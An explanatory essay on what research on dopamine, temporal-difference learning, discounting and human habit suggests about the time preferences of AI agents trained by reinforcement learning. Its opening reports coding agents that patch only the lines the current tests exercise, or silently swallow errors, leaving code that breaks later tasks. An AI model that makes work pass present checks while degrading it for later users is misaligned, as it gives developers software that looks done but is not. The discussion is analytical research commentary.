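# What studies of human craving and habit formation suggest about learned agents' time preferences

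## What would it mean for a trained agent to be impatient?

Time preference is how differently a chooser values an outcome depending on when it comes. Economists usually measure it by offering people a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and they call someone who keeps taking the smaller one impatient. Psychologists and neuroscientists have added that people also act short-sightedly out of habit and because they crave things they may not even enjoy. Part of the theory behind this work came from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Developers now use it to train AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, and some of what those agents do also looks impatient.

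In an example from *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent (Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash) worked through three successive tasks from the real history of parse_crontab, a small Python library that reads job schedules. The first task was to make the library work under Python 3, which had dropped xrange, a name the old code used. The human developer had defined the missing name once, at the top of the file, so that all the code in the file could use it. The agent rewrote only the lines that the task exercised. Both solutions passed the tests for the first two tasks. By the third, however, the file contained new code from the developers that used xrange, and with the agent's solution 8 of 10 tests failed in places unrelated to the task.

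Programmers call this technical debt, which *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) defines as design or implementation choices that put short-term speed before long-term quality. How often agents create it is less clear than the anecdote suggests. Across 1,996 later tasks, Pan and colleagues found that agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own earlier code than when they started from the developers' code. But most of that loss came from earlier code that already failed its own tests, which is ordinary error rather than a choice to favor speed over later quality. When the agent's code passed every earlier test, the disadvantage disappeared.

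In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept only agent code that passed the existing tests. Later tasks still failed more often than they did with human code in 12 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. The clearest sign of trouble in the code was a change in how it checked inputs or handled errors, such as silently returning an empty value where the human version would have stopped with an error. So the crontab case is real but may not be typical.

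If the choice was short-sighted, there are at least three possible explanations. The agent may discount steeply, so that it considers the later breakage but gives it little weight because it is later. A bigger or nearer breakage would then change its choice. Or the agent may act out of habit. It has practised patching the line that raises the error in many similar situations, and it will keep doing so even when the result is no longer valuable. Or its goal may end with the task. In that case the agent acts only to make the present tests pass and has no later outcomes to discount. If all three tasks were put into one assignment, the same agent might well define the name at the top of the file.

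A more mundane possibility is that the agent failed to foresee the problem, in which case a one-line warning would fix it. Pan and colleagues ran every task in a fresh session and carried over only the code, so the agent had no warning of later tasks. The patch would look the same under all of these explanations, and we need to define some terms before we can distinguish them.

### Reward, return and the discount factor

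In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps. At each step it is in some state (such as a position in a maze), takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. An episode is one training attempt, such as one game or one run through the maze, and it ends when no further reward counts.

Training aims at a high return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones marked down:

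G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … = Σ γ^t r_t

Here r_t is the reward t steps from now, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the average return the agent gets if it starts there and follows its policy. A state that gives no immediate reward can still have a high value if it leads to large rewards later.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 100 ten steps away counts for about 35. With γ at 0.99, it counts for about 90. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, and at γ = 1 future rewards are not discounted.

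A common rule of thumb converts γ into an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. This is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. If an agent with γ = 0.9 receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its return is 10, the same as if it had counted ten steps in full and ignored the rest. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives another interpretation, in which everything has a 1−γ chance of stopping at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.99 expects to last about 100 steps.

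The word "horizon" is slightly misleading, because rewards beyond it still count. When γ is 0.99, a reward at the horizon, 100 steps away, keeps 37% of its weight. The horizon is also measured in steps, so its length in seconds depends on how long each step lasts. Murphy notes that if each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of two seconds.

By contrast, anything that happens after an episode ends adds nothing to the return, however high γ is. An agent trained with γ = 1 on 50-step episodes gives full weight to the reward at step 50 and no weight to anything later.

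### Three things that "time preference" can mean

The training discount is the weight the training procedure gives to later rewards, which designers set through γ and episode length. Revealed discounting is the rate at which the agent's own choices trade reward size against delay. The time horizon of its motives is how far ahead the outcomes it ultimately aims for are. None of these can be safely inferred from another, so an agent trained on short tasks does not necessarily care only about the short term.

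Designers often choose the discount factor γ for reasons that have nothing to do with patience. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that with neural networks, a lower γ generally makes performance more stable, even when the objective includes no discounting. For language models, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. The model often receives a single reward at the end of its response, so a correct answer gets the same reward after a hundred words as after ten thousand.

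Setting the discount factor γ below 1 makes long answers worth less, and in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained this way gave shorter answers with about the same accuracy. *GEM* (2025) describes a similar effect in a game where a model has to guess a number between 1 and 50. A smaller γ pushed the model towards halving the range with each guess, which is the best strategy. This isn't impatience in the ordinary sense, because γ penalises the number of words or turns, and neither setting teaches the model whether to take 50 dollars today or 100 next year.

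We can measure an agent's impatience by having it choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, which is to treat each option as a reward multiplied by a weight that depends on its delay, and find the weights that best fit the choices. If an agent is indifferent between 50 now and 100 in ten steps, a ten-step delay has a weight of one half. At a constant discount rate, that means a discount factor γ of about 0.93 per step. The rate need not be constant, and for people, researchers usually fit hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones.

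A single choice reveals very little, however. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an example in which the right-hand branch of a path gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its return is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1 and highest at γ = 0.5. Suppose that the left-hand branch gives a certain reward of 8 immediately. An agent with γ below 0.2 goes left because it gives little weight to the 50. An agent with γ above 0.8 also goes left, because it gives the later loss almost as much weight as the 50. An observer who sees only that the agent goes left cannot tell whether it discounts the future heavily or very little.

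An agent's time horizon can also make it look impatient when it is not. Rios-Sialer and colleagues distinguish the degree of time preference from the time horizon, the future moment at which outcomes are judged. One of their tests offers $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, such as $100,000, in ten years. Someone who needs the money within three years and takes the $20,000 is not being impatient, because the larger sum would arrive too late to be of use. Similarly, a coding agent whose goal ends with its task has little reason to prevent bugs that would appear next year, so neglecting them would not show impatience.

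The length of a training episode does not directly show how far ahead an agent's motives reach. No reward in training depended on what happened after the episode ended, but an agent that wants to pass the tests and one that wants the software to keep working indefinitely earn the same reward as long as both goals call for the same code. Equal reward gives no reason to favour either goal, though other factors may, such as which goal is easier to learn. Short-sighted behaviour does not prove short-term motives either, because an agent with long-term aims may have good reason to collect the near reward first.

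### How developers make a language model

Most of today's agents run on language models, and learning from reward is only the last stage of their training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for one family of models. The network first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. It then learns to imitate examples of good responses, and after that to favour the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning follows. In the scheme that Yang and colleagues set out, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, an episode is one complete response, and the reward may depend on whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Finally, the developers fix the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and put the model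 to use. In ordinary use the model can still respond to new input, but it receives no reward and its weights don't change.

For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, text prediction and related stages took about 47 days, and all later stages, including reinforcement learning, took about 9.

An agent trained by reward alone, such as a program that learns a video game from scratch, is a much simpler case than a language model. It starts with no knowledge of the game, and its preferences come from its rewards, its surroundings and the way its network generalises. Before its first reward, a language model can already continue text by people who save, procrastinate, cut corners and warn one another against cutting corners. When it patches a single line, the cause may be the rewards or the hurried patches it learned to predict. Each of the three failures, of foresight, weight and habit, can therefore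 originate before training applies any discount factor γ. In the crontab case, the failed tests at the third task did not correct the model because it was no longer learning.

### What psychology can lend

Psychologists have long faced this problem in studying people and rats. A man who eats crisps in front of the television every night could be doing so for any of several reasons, which an observer could not tell apart just by watching him. He may put immediate pleasure before his health. He may reach for the bowl out of habit at that hour. Or the sight of the packet may make him want crisps even though he no longer much likes the taste.

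Experimenters therefore built tests to distinguish between these explanations. To measure discounting, they vary the size and delay of rewards. In outcome devaluation, they make the food worthless after training, for example by letting the animal eat its fill, and check whether the animal still works for it. They also measure how strongly a cue attracts someone separately from how much the person enjoys the reward it predicts, because this attraction, known as incentive salience or "wanting", can diverge from enjoyment. These tests rely largely on behaviour, so one can at least try to build counterparts for a trained agent. The agent is easier to test in one respect, because an experimenter can give the same fixed copy the same choice a thousand times.

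The other reason to look at people is that the two fields share their mathematics. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review that covers both brains and machines, uses one set of definitions of value, policy and discounted return for both. It also distinguishes model-based from model-free methods, a distinction that habit researchers have found useful. A model-based method works out the consequences of an action from knowledge of how the world responds, while a model-free method looks up a stored value. The lookup is quick, but the value goes out of date when the world changes.

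One way to learn such stored values is temporal difference (TD) learning, which corrects each prediction towards the next one. The size of the correction depends on the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the learner's estimate of the value of its previous state, r is the reward it then received, and V(s′) is its estimate of the value of the state it reached. If V(s) and V(s′) are both 10, r is 2, and γ is 0.9, then δ is 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 1. The outcome was slightly better than estimated, so the learner raises V(s).

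Neuroscientists have used the same δ to model the signal that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, carries when a reward surprises an animal. The formula for δ includes γ, which engineers can look up in a trained agent's settings file but researchers have to infer from the firing of an animal's cells.

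## What does dopamine teach, and how far ahead does it look?

Most neuroscientists start from the idea that a brief burst of dopamine signals a reward prediction error, meaning that something has just turned out better than the animal predicted. On this view, the burst is a teaching signal that strengthens whatever prediction would have made the event less surprising.

Psychologists knew that learning depends on surprise before anyone saw this in dopamine cells. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which Leon Kamin taught rats that a cue predicted an outcome, then added a new cue alongside the old one. The new cue came before the outcome every time, but the rats learned nothing about it because the old cue already predicted the outcome. Psychologists call this blocking. When later experimenters changed the outcome, for example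 by making it larger, rats learned about the new cue too.

### The error moves from the juice to the cue

TD learning applies the same principle to every moment within a trial, through the reward prediction error δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Suppose a monkey hears a tone, waits through a short pause and then gets juice worth 10. Let γ be 0.9 per step, and let each error move the earlier prediction by half the error. All values start at 0, and the value just before the tone stays at 0 because the tone comes at unpredictable times.

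| Trial | Error at the tone | Error at the pause | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| After many trials | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 8.1 | 0 | −10 |

On the first trial the juice is completely unexpected, and the value of the pause rises from 0 to 5. On the second trial, reaching the pause is therefore better than expected, and the error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 raises the value of the tone to 2.25. By the third trial the tone itself produces an error. In the end the pause has a value of 10 and the tone a value of 9, so only the tone is still a surprise. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error when it was due is 0 − 10 = −10.

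In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine cells in macaques behave much like the bottom rows of this table. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80% of the cells in those experiments fired more when an unexpected reward or a reward-predicting cue appeared, fired at their usual rate when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward didn't arrive. The remaining cells didn't follow this pattern, and later work has found many dopamine cells whose activity doesn't look like a prediction error. The pattern is clearest in cells that run from the ventral tegmental area, a small region in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens. The nucleus accumbens is part of the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions.

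*Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that dopamine neurons fire more after a cue that predicts a larger or more probable reward. Cues for a small, likely reward and a large, unlikely one evoke the same response if the two rewards are worth the same on average, as they would if the neurons encoded value as a single number.

Steinberg and colleagues returned to Kamin's blocking experiment to test whether the burst causes the learning, which recordings cannot show. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen cells respond to light so that an experimenter can switch them on through an optical fibre. In a blocked rat, the reward is fully predicted, so there should be no burst when it arrives. When the researchers triggered one artificially, the rats learned about the new cue. Dudhabhate and Costa add that other groups have imitated negative prediction errors by inhibiting the same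 cells.

### Different cells have different horizons

In the worked example, the final response to the tone is 8.1 because the juice is two steps away and 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. A longer wait would make it smaller. Experimenters can therefore estimate γ in a living brain by teaching an animal several cues, each followed by the same reward after a different delay, and measuring how fast the response to the cue shrinks as the delay grows.

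Kobayashi and Schultz did this with monkeys. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* summarises their results: dopamine responses fell with delay along a roughly hyperbolic curve, at a rate similar to the same animals' discounting when they chose between rewards. This is some evidence that the dopamine signal is connected to how the animals discount delayed rewards in their choices.

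Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, studied dopamine cells individually. Mice learned four odours that signalled water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The researchers recorded 78 identified dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area and analysed the 50 that responded clearly enough. Some cells responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while in others the response declined gradually as the delay grew. The fitted discount factor averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Water ten seconds away therefore counts for 0.3% of its full value in a cell with the average discount factor, and about 7% in a cell one standard deviation higher.

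An exponential curve fitted the individual cells better than a hyperbolic one, unlike in the monkeys. The two results may be compatible, since many exponential curves with different rates can add up to something close to a hyperbola.

The differences between cells also seem to persist across tasks. Masset and colleagues recorded 90 cells while mice moved down a virtual corridor towards water. As the reward came nearer, activity ramped up in 53 cells and down in 32, and a spread of discount factors accounted for both patterns. For the 43 cells recorded in both tasks, the discount factors in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45, which is moderate but hard to explain if the spread were only noise.

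One reason a brain might use several discount factors is that a single discounted value mixes up size and delay. With γ at 0.5 per second, 4 drops of water in two seconds and 16 drops in four seconds are both worth 1. With γ at 0.9, they are worth about 3.2 and 10.5. A brain that has both sets of values can tell the two cases apart and work out how much water will come and when.

Masset and colleagues also simulated agents in a maze with two forks. Most places in the maze gave a small random reward or penalty, and each fork had one branch that led to a certain reward of 1. At one fork that reward was far away, so an agent with a low γ gave it little weight. At the other it was close, and an agent with a high γ did worse because it also counted the random rewards further on, which it had not sampled often enough to average out. With limited experience, the best agent with one discount factor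 chose correctly 83% of the time, and an agent with two did so 94% of the time.

A companion study by Margarida Sousa and colleagues, also in *Nature*, varied the size of rewards as well as their delay. According to *Many Possible Futures* (2025), an account from their institute, the Champalimaud Foundation, dozens of dopamine cells differed in how much weight they gave to delayed rewards and, separately, in whether they responded more to rewards that were larger or smaller than expected. Together the cells carried a map of when a reward might come and how big it might be. In simulations, agents with access to such a map could change their choices quickly when their needs changed, for example by favouring fast, small rewards when hungry, without first learning new values.

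Sousa and colleagues also found that when rewards usually came late, the cells became more sensitive to late rewards but kept their relative positions. An animal's measured discount factor therefore depends partly on the timing of rewards in the task. Estimates also differ between laboratories. Sousa and colleagues' data give a discount factor of about 0.9 per second, while Masset and colleagues' figure is 0.56. A reward ten seconds away would keep 35% of its value under the first estimate and 0.3% under the second.

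Time horizons also vary with the part of the striatum that receives the dopamine. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, measured dopamine release in rats that had learned that different tones signalled a reward after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. In the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, the response to the 0.6-second tone was nearly as large as the response to an immediate reward. In the dorsolateral striatum, which deals with quick movements, it was much smaller. The dorsomedial striatum was in between. Researchers have linked the dorsolateral region to habits, and Mohebi and colleagues suggest this may be because the outcome of an action lies too far ahead to affect calculations there.

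A long horizon also has a drawback. When the tones instead signalled a 75%, 25% or 0% chance of a sugar pellet, ventral dopamine responses were slow to differ between them. Over a horizon of many trials, plenty of pellets will arrive whichever tone has just sounded, so each tone changes the expected total very little.

*Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* (Enomoto, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) found similar evidence in monkeys. It analysed 51 dopamine cells in animals that had to find a rewarded target and could then choose it again for further rewards. Cells in the ventromedial midbrain tended to reflect more of the later rewards than dorsolateral cells did. The fitted discount factor averaged 0.96 in one group of nine cells, but this is a per-trial figure, so we can't compare it directly with the per-second figures from mice.

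### Does the brain learn forwards or backwards?

TD learning runs forwards, from a cue to whatever follows it, but Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* that animals learn backwards, from a reward to whatever came before it.

In one experiment, mice heard a quarter-second tone and got sugar water shortly afterwards. The next tone came about a minute later for one group and about ten minutes later for another. The one-minute mice needed 94 trials on average before they started licking in response to the tone, while the ten-minute mice needed 8.8. Both groups therefore took roughly an hour and a half to learn, even though the one-minute mice had ten times as many trials in that time. A dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, emerging after 36 trials in the one-minute group and 3.6 in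 the ten-minute group.

The pattern held for gaps from 30 seconds to ten minutes, with mice learning ten times as much per trial when the gap was ten times longer. It failed for gaps of an hour, where the mice took 3.6 trials to learn instead of the predicted 1.3.

Mice that got six trials a day at one-minute intervals still learned slowly, so having only six rewards a day and staying keen doesn't explain why the ten-minute mice learned faster. The mice on six one-minute trials also learned slowly if they stayed in the apparatus for most of an hour afterwards, which rules out time in the apparatus as the explanation. Extra tones during the ten-minute gaps did not slow learning. The strongest test rewarded only half the tones in the one-minute schedule, which doubled the time between rewards without changing the time between tones. Those mice learned after 45 rewards instead of 94.

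Standard TD learning does not explain this. In the worked example, each update moved the prediction by half the error, however long the monkey waited between trials. A modeller can choose another fraction, but the formula does not tie that fraction to the time between rewards.

Burke and colleagues' alternative, a model they call ANCCR, updates its estimate of how often a cue comes before a reward whenever a reward arrives. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn that into a prediction:

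p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

If the tone comes before 90% of rewards, and tones are twice as common as rewards, then 45% of tones lead to a reward. The model tracks the overall rates of tones and rewards continuously, but it can update p(cue | reward), the share of rewards preceded by the tone, only when there is a reward. For that estimate to cover the same stretch of the past as the overall rates, the model has to learn more from each reward when rewards are rare. If rewards are ten times rarer, each one has to count ten times as much, as it did in the mice.

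A second result counts against the simplest TD models. In the worked example, withholding the juice on trial 2 would produce an error of −5 when the tone still produces none. The dip should therefore appear before the response to the tone, or at least at the same time. Burke and colleagues saw the opposite in mice that got a reward after half the tones. The response to the tone emerged after 25 unrewarded trials, and the dip only after 107. They accept that a TD model might fit if animals learned the timing of the reward at a later stage.

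When Burke and colleagues gave a TD model a learning rate that grew with the time between rewards, it fitted the mice's behaviour almost as well as ANCCR did. The modified model still predicted that widely spaced training would take longer overall, and Burke and colleagues call the change ad hoc. That criticism seems fair, but the close fit means that the findings on learning speed challenge one part of TD theory more than the whole of it.

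Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, found what looks like the TD formula in the brain's wiring. They first had mice smell an odour, then, instead of giving a reward, used light to stimulate dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens. Over days of training, the odour began to evoke dopamine, and omitting the stimulation made dopamine dip. Both effects were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. Training also strengthened the response to the odour in D1 neurons, a group of accumbens cells whose activity resembled a value prediction.

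Campbell and colleagues then stimulated the D1 neurons directly in untrained mice, in effect creating an artificial value signal. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and dipped when it stopped, so it tracked changes in the signal. During long, steady stimulation, it settled slightly below its normal level. The TD formula predicts this lower level if γ is below 1, because with no reward and a constant value V, the error is γV − V, which is negative. If V is 10 and γ is 0.9, for example, the error is −1. The researchers used such responses to estimate a γ of 0.53 per second, close to the 0.56 from Masset and colleagues' mice.

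They propose that γ depends on the balance between a fast excitatory effect of D1 neurons on dopamine cells and a slower inhibitory one. If so, part of an animal's impatience might come from how these two kinds of cell are wired together. Nobody has yet tested whether changing that balance changes an animal's choices. The regional pattern is also puzzling. In these mice, γ was, if anything, higher in the dorsal striatum than in the accumbens, though the difference was not statistically significant. Mohebi and colleagues found the reverse pattern in rats.

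The two studies mostly explain different things. Campbell and colleagues explain how dopamine cells could compute an error from one moment to the next, but not why mice learn ten times as much from a reward that comes one-tenth as often. Burke and colleagues explain the speed of learning and the late dip, but their model as they present it doesn't predict the response to steady D1 stimulation. A brain could conceivably compute TD errors and also scale its learning by the time between rewards. But the dispute makes the discount factors above less certain, because researchers obtained them by assuming that dopamine signals a TD error. If it signals something else, the cells still respond less to later rewards, but the fitted γ may not be the rate at which the brain discounts them.

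### From a fraction of a second to years

At 0.56 per second, a reward one minute away keeps less than a trillionth of its value. Someone who discounted this steeply would not wait a few minutes for food to cook, yet people train for careers and save for old age. How can a brief dopamine signal that discounts the future so steeply support plans that span years?

A dopamine burst lasts a fraction of a second, but what it teaches can guide behaviour much later. *Heads for learning, tails for memory* describes the prediction error as a teaching signal for values that the brain stores for the long term.

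TD learning can also work without linking a distant reward directly to the action that led to it. In the worked example, the tone and the juice never occurred together. The pause gained value from the juice, and the tone then gained value from the pause. In the same way, a good mark can become rewarding to a student because marks have led to praise and opportunities in the past. The student then gets immediate feedback on work whose benefits will come only years later.

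The discount still applies at every link, so the total discount depends on how the chain is divided into links. Mohebi and colleagues point out that if the brain applies a fixed discount at each change of state, a region whose state changes quickly will discount more per second. It follows that a chain with few links can cover a long time with little discounting. At γ = 0.9 per link, a reward two links away keeps 81% of its value, whether the links last seconds or months. It is unclear how much real brains do this over long periods, since the experiments cover seconds and minutes.

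Dopamine responses also reflect knowledge beyond direct experience of reward. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes experiments in which animals first saw cue A followed by cue B, with no reward. Later, B alone came with a reward. When the animals saw A again, their dopamine cells responded to it, although A had never come with a reward. The animals had apparently linked A to the reward through B.

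People can act for outcomes much further ahead than the seconds covered by dopamine's teaching signal, because they can plan and use language. A thirty-year-old who pays into a pension has never been rewarded for doing so. Someone explained what happens to people without savings, and the thirty-year-old can work out the rest from knowledge of how the world responds. Choosing actions this way is called model-based control, and the knowledge it uses can concern outcomes any distance in the future. But the signal's short horizon may well affect which plans a person finds easy to stick to.

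### Value signals inside language models

Researchers have also found signals that resemble prediction errors inside language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B a simple text game. Llama's first choice, left or right, led to one of two rooms and earned nothing. It then chose again for a reward. Llama played 30 rounds with the earlier ones in its prompt and often found the best route. A learning model that took later rewards into account fitted Llama's choices better than one with γ set to 0.

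The researchers examined Llama's internal activity using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to describe a model's activity as a limited number of separate features. One feature, in the 34th of Llama's 80 layers, correlated at 0.58 with the TD error that a standard learning program would have computed at the same point. Switching that feature off made Llama play worse, while switching off the feature least related to the TD error had no comparable effect.

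This is better evidence than a correlation alone, but the feature functions differently from dopamine. Llama's weights did not change during the game, so the signal produced no learning that lasted beyond the prompt. The signal also arose in a model trained only to predict text, not on reward. Tracking prediction errors presumably helps such a model predict what a learner will do next. Demircan and colleagues found similar signals when Llama was predicting a sequence of names that involved no rewards.

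Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer to a mathematical problem would be correct. The probe still worked when it was given fewer than 1% of the numbers that make up that activity. The researchers named this subset "value neurons". They also found a similarly small set of "dopamine neurons" that tracked how much each paragraph of reasoning raised or lowered the chance of a correct answer.

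When Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero, one model's accuracy on a set of mathematical problems fell from 75% to an average of 20% across the four layers they tried. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. In a layer where they also tested factual questions, accuracy on those questions barely changed, which suggests that they had not disabled the model as a whole. They call the causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with unusually active ones. Factual questions may also be a weak comparison, since a short answer might survive damage that ruins a long calculation.

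The names also suggest more than the experiment measured. "Value" here means the chance of getting the answer right, since the researchers defined a correct answer as a reward of 1. A model could track that chance accurately even if success didn't matter to it. The result also isn't evidence about the model's time preference, because the researchers chose the discount factor when they trained the probe.

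Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, asked whether such information affects what an agent does. They had three open models navigate small grids with obstacles and shop on a simulated website. The agents often went in circles. In the grids, a probe could usually pick out the best next move from a model's internal activity, even when the model chose a worse one. Depending on the model, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34 to 58% of situations, and the reverse happened in less than 2%.

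A probe can find information that the model never uses as a value, so Luo and colleagues tried changing the model's activity. Pushing it in the direction the probe read had little effect on the agents' choices. They then worked out how the activity naturally changes when one option becomes better than another, and added that change instead. The weakest model's success rate in the grids rose from 14% to 30%, and the other two improved by 6 and 9 percentage points. The models are small by the standards of late 2026, but the results show that an agent can make a short-sighted move while its network contains the information needed to make a better one.

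## Why do people change their minds as a reward comes near?

Someone who takes 50 dollars today over 100 dollars in a month may also prefer 100 dollars in three months to 50 in two. The extra wait is a month both times, so a person who discounted every month at the same rate would make the same choice in both cases. Two months later the 50 dollars is available at once, and the person who had planned to wait may well take it. Psychologists and economists call this a preference reversal. Such reversals can follow from the shape of the curve that relates value to delay, as well as from weak willpower, which people often blame.

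### Three discount curves

Exponential discounting applies the same γ for every day of delay, so a reward of size A after a delay D has the value

V = A × γ^D

The usual formula for hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at first and then flattens, comes from the psychologist James Mazur:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A larger k means steeper discounting. Smokers, for example, tend to have a larger k than non-smokers. The table compares the two curves for a choice between a reward of 50 and one of 100 that comes 30 days later, with γ = 0.97 per day and k = 0.1 per day.

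| Days until the 50 | Exponential value of the 50 | Exponential value of the 100 | Hyperbolic value of the 50 | Hyperbolic value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 20 | 27.2 | 21.8 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 0 | 50 | 40.1 | 50 | 25 |

Under exponential discounting, the 50 is worth more than the 100 at every distance. Adding 60 days multiplies both values by 0.97^60, or about 0.16, so their order stays the same. Someone with a higher γ might prefer the 100, but they would also prefer it at every distance, because a single exponential rate never produces a reversal.

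Under hyperbolic discounting, the 100 is worth more than the 50 when the 50 is 60 days away. The two are worth the same when the 50 is 20 days away, and after that the 50 is worth more. This happens because a 30-day delay cuts the value of an immediate 100 to 25, but when the 100 is already 60 days away, another 30 days only reduces its value from 14.3 to 10.

The economist David Laibson popularised a simpler formula, quasi-hyperbolic discounting. An immediate reward keeps its full value, while any later reward is worth β × γ^D × A, where β is a one-off penalty for not being immediate. (Economists usually write δ for γ, but δ is also the symbol for the reward prediction error.) Suppose β is 0.7 and γ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. Then 50 today beats 60 tomorrow, which is worth only 42. If both are a year away, they are worth 35 and 42, so the 60 wins. *It will be worth it, in the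 end* explains that both formulas predict people will reverse their choice as the rewards approach. With Laibson's, the switch happens only when the smaller reward becomes immediate, whereas in the table it happens 20 days earlier.

### Do people really reverse their choices?

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, describe a test that Mazur devised for animals. One lever gives a small reward after a fixed delay, and another gives a larger reward after a delay that the experimenter adjusts until the animal chooses both equally often. Suppose an animal is indifferent between one pellet immediately and two pellets in 10 seconds. If the single pellet is then delayed by 10 seconds, exponential discounting predicts that the animal will wait up to 20 seconds for two, while hyperbolic discounting predicts up to 30. Animals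 and people tend to follow the hyperbolic pattern.

*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study to look for this reversal in people, covering 13,629 participants in 61 countries. Americans first chose between 500 dollars now and 550 in a year, and participants elsewhere saw similar amounts relative to local incomes. Later questions varied the amounts and dates. Someone who preferred 500 now to 550 in a year, but 550 in two years to 500 in one, showed what the paper calls present bias.

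Present bias appeared in every country, and differences between countries explained only 8% of the variation in it. But most people didn't show it. The most common of the five anomalies tested was discounting gains more than losses, which 40% of participants did, and 54% showed at least one anomaly. People who never reverse their preferences are not necessarily patient. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that people in worse financial circumstances may show fewer anomalies because they consistently take the earlier money.

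Participants in the study answered questions about hypothetical money, all in one sitting. Their answers showed how preferences depend on the dates, but could not show whether anyone would change their mind when the date arrived. To find that out, researchers have to ask the same people again.

*Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2014) reviews several studies of such changes of mind. In one, people chose healthy snacks more often when ordering a week ahead than when the snacks were in front of them. In another, George Ainslie and Varda Haendel asked people on a Monday to choose between a smaller sum on Friday and a larger one the following Monday, then asked again on Friday. The most common pattern was to plan to wait for the larger sum, then take the smaller one on Friday.

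Later studies with money did not confirm this. Serdar Sayman and Ayse Öncüler used a similar design and found the opposite. Daniel Read and colleagues followed people for several weeks, using real payments, and found that they did not switch to the smaller, earlier sum significantly more often than to the larger, later one. The same participants had shown ordinary hyperbolic discounting when they answered all the questions at once.

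*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) helps explain how the two kinds of test can disagree. People's choices are stationary if, on a given day, adding the same delay to both options doesn't change which they prefer. Their choices are time consistent if they still prefer the same option when asked again later about the same dates. At least half of the participants were time consistent, but only three quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the people who did change their minds had stationary preferences, so their change of mind had some other cause, such as a new need for money.

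Another possibility is that people measure delays from the earliest available reward rather than from the present. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2010) found that discounting was equally curved whether the earlier option was immediate or every option came after an added delay. Someone who discounts this way chooses between 50 in 60 days and 100 in 90 days much as they would between 50 now and 100 in 30 days. Their discounting is hyperbolic, but it doesn't predict that their preference will reverse as the rewards come near.

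### A reward that might never arrive

In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou proposed that people discount delayed rewards because the rewards may be lost before they arrive. A borrower may default, or another animal may find a hidden store of food. If the risk is a known, constant λ per day, the chance that the reward survives for D days is e^(−λD), so discounting for that risk is exponential.

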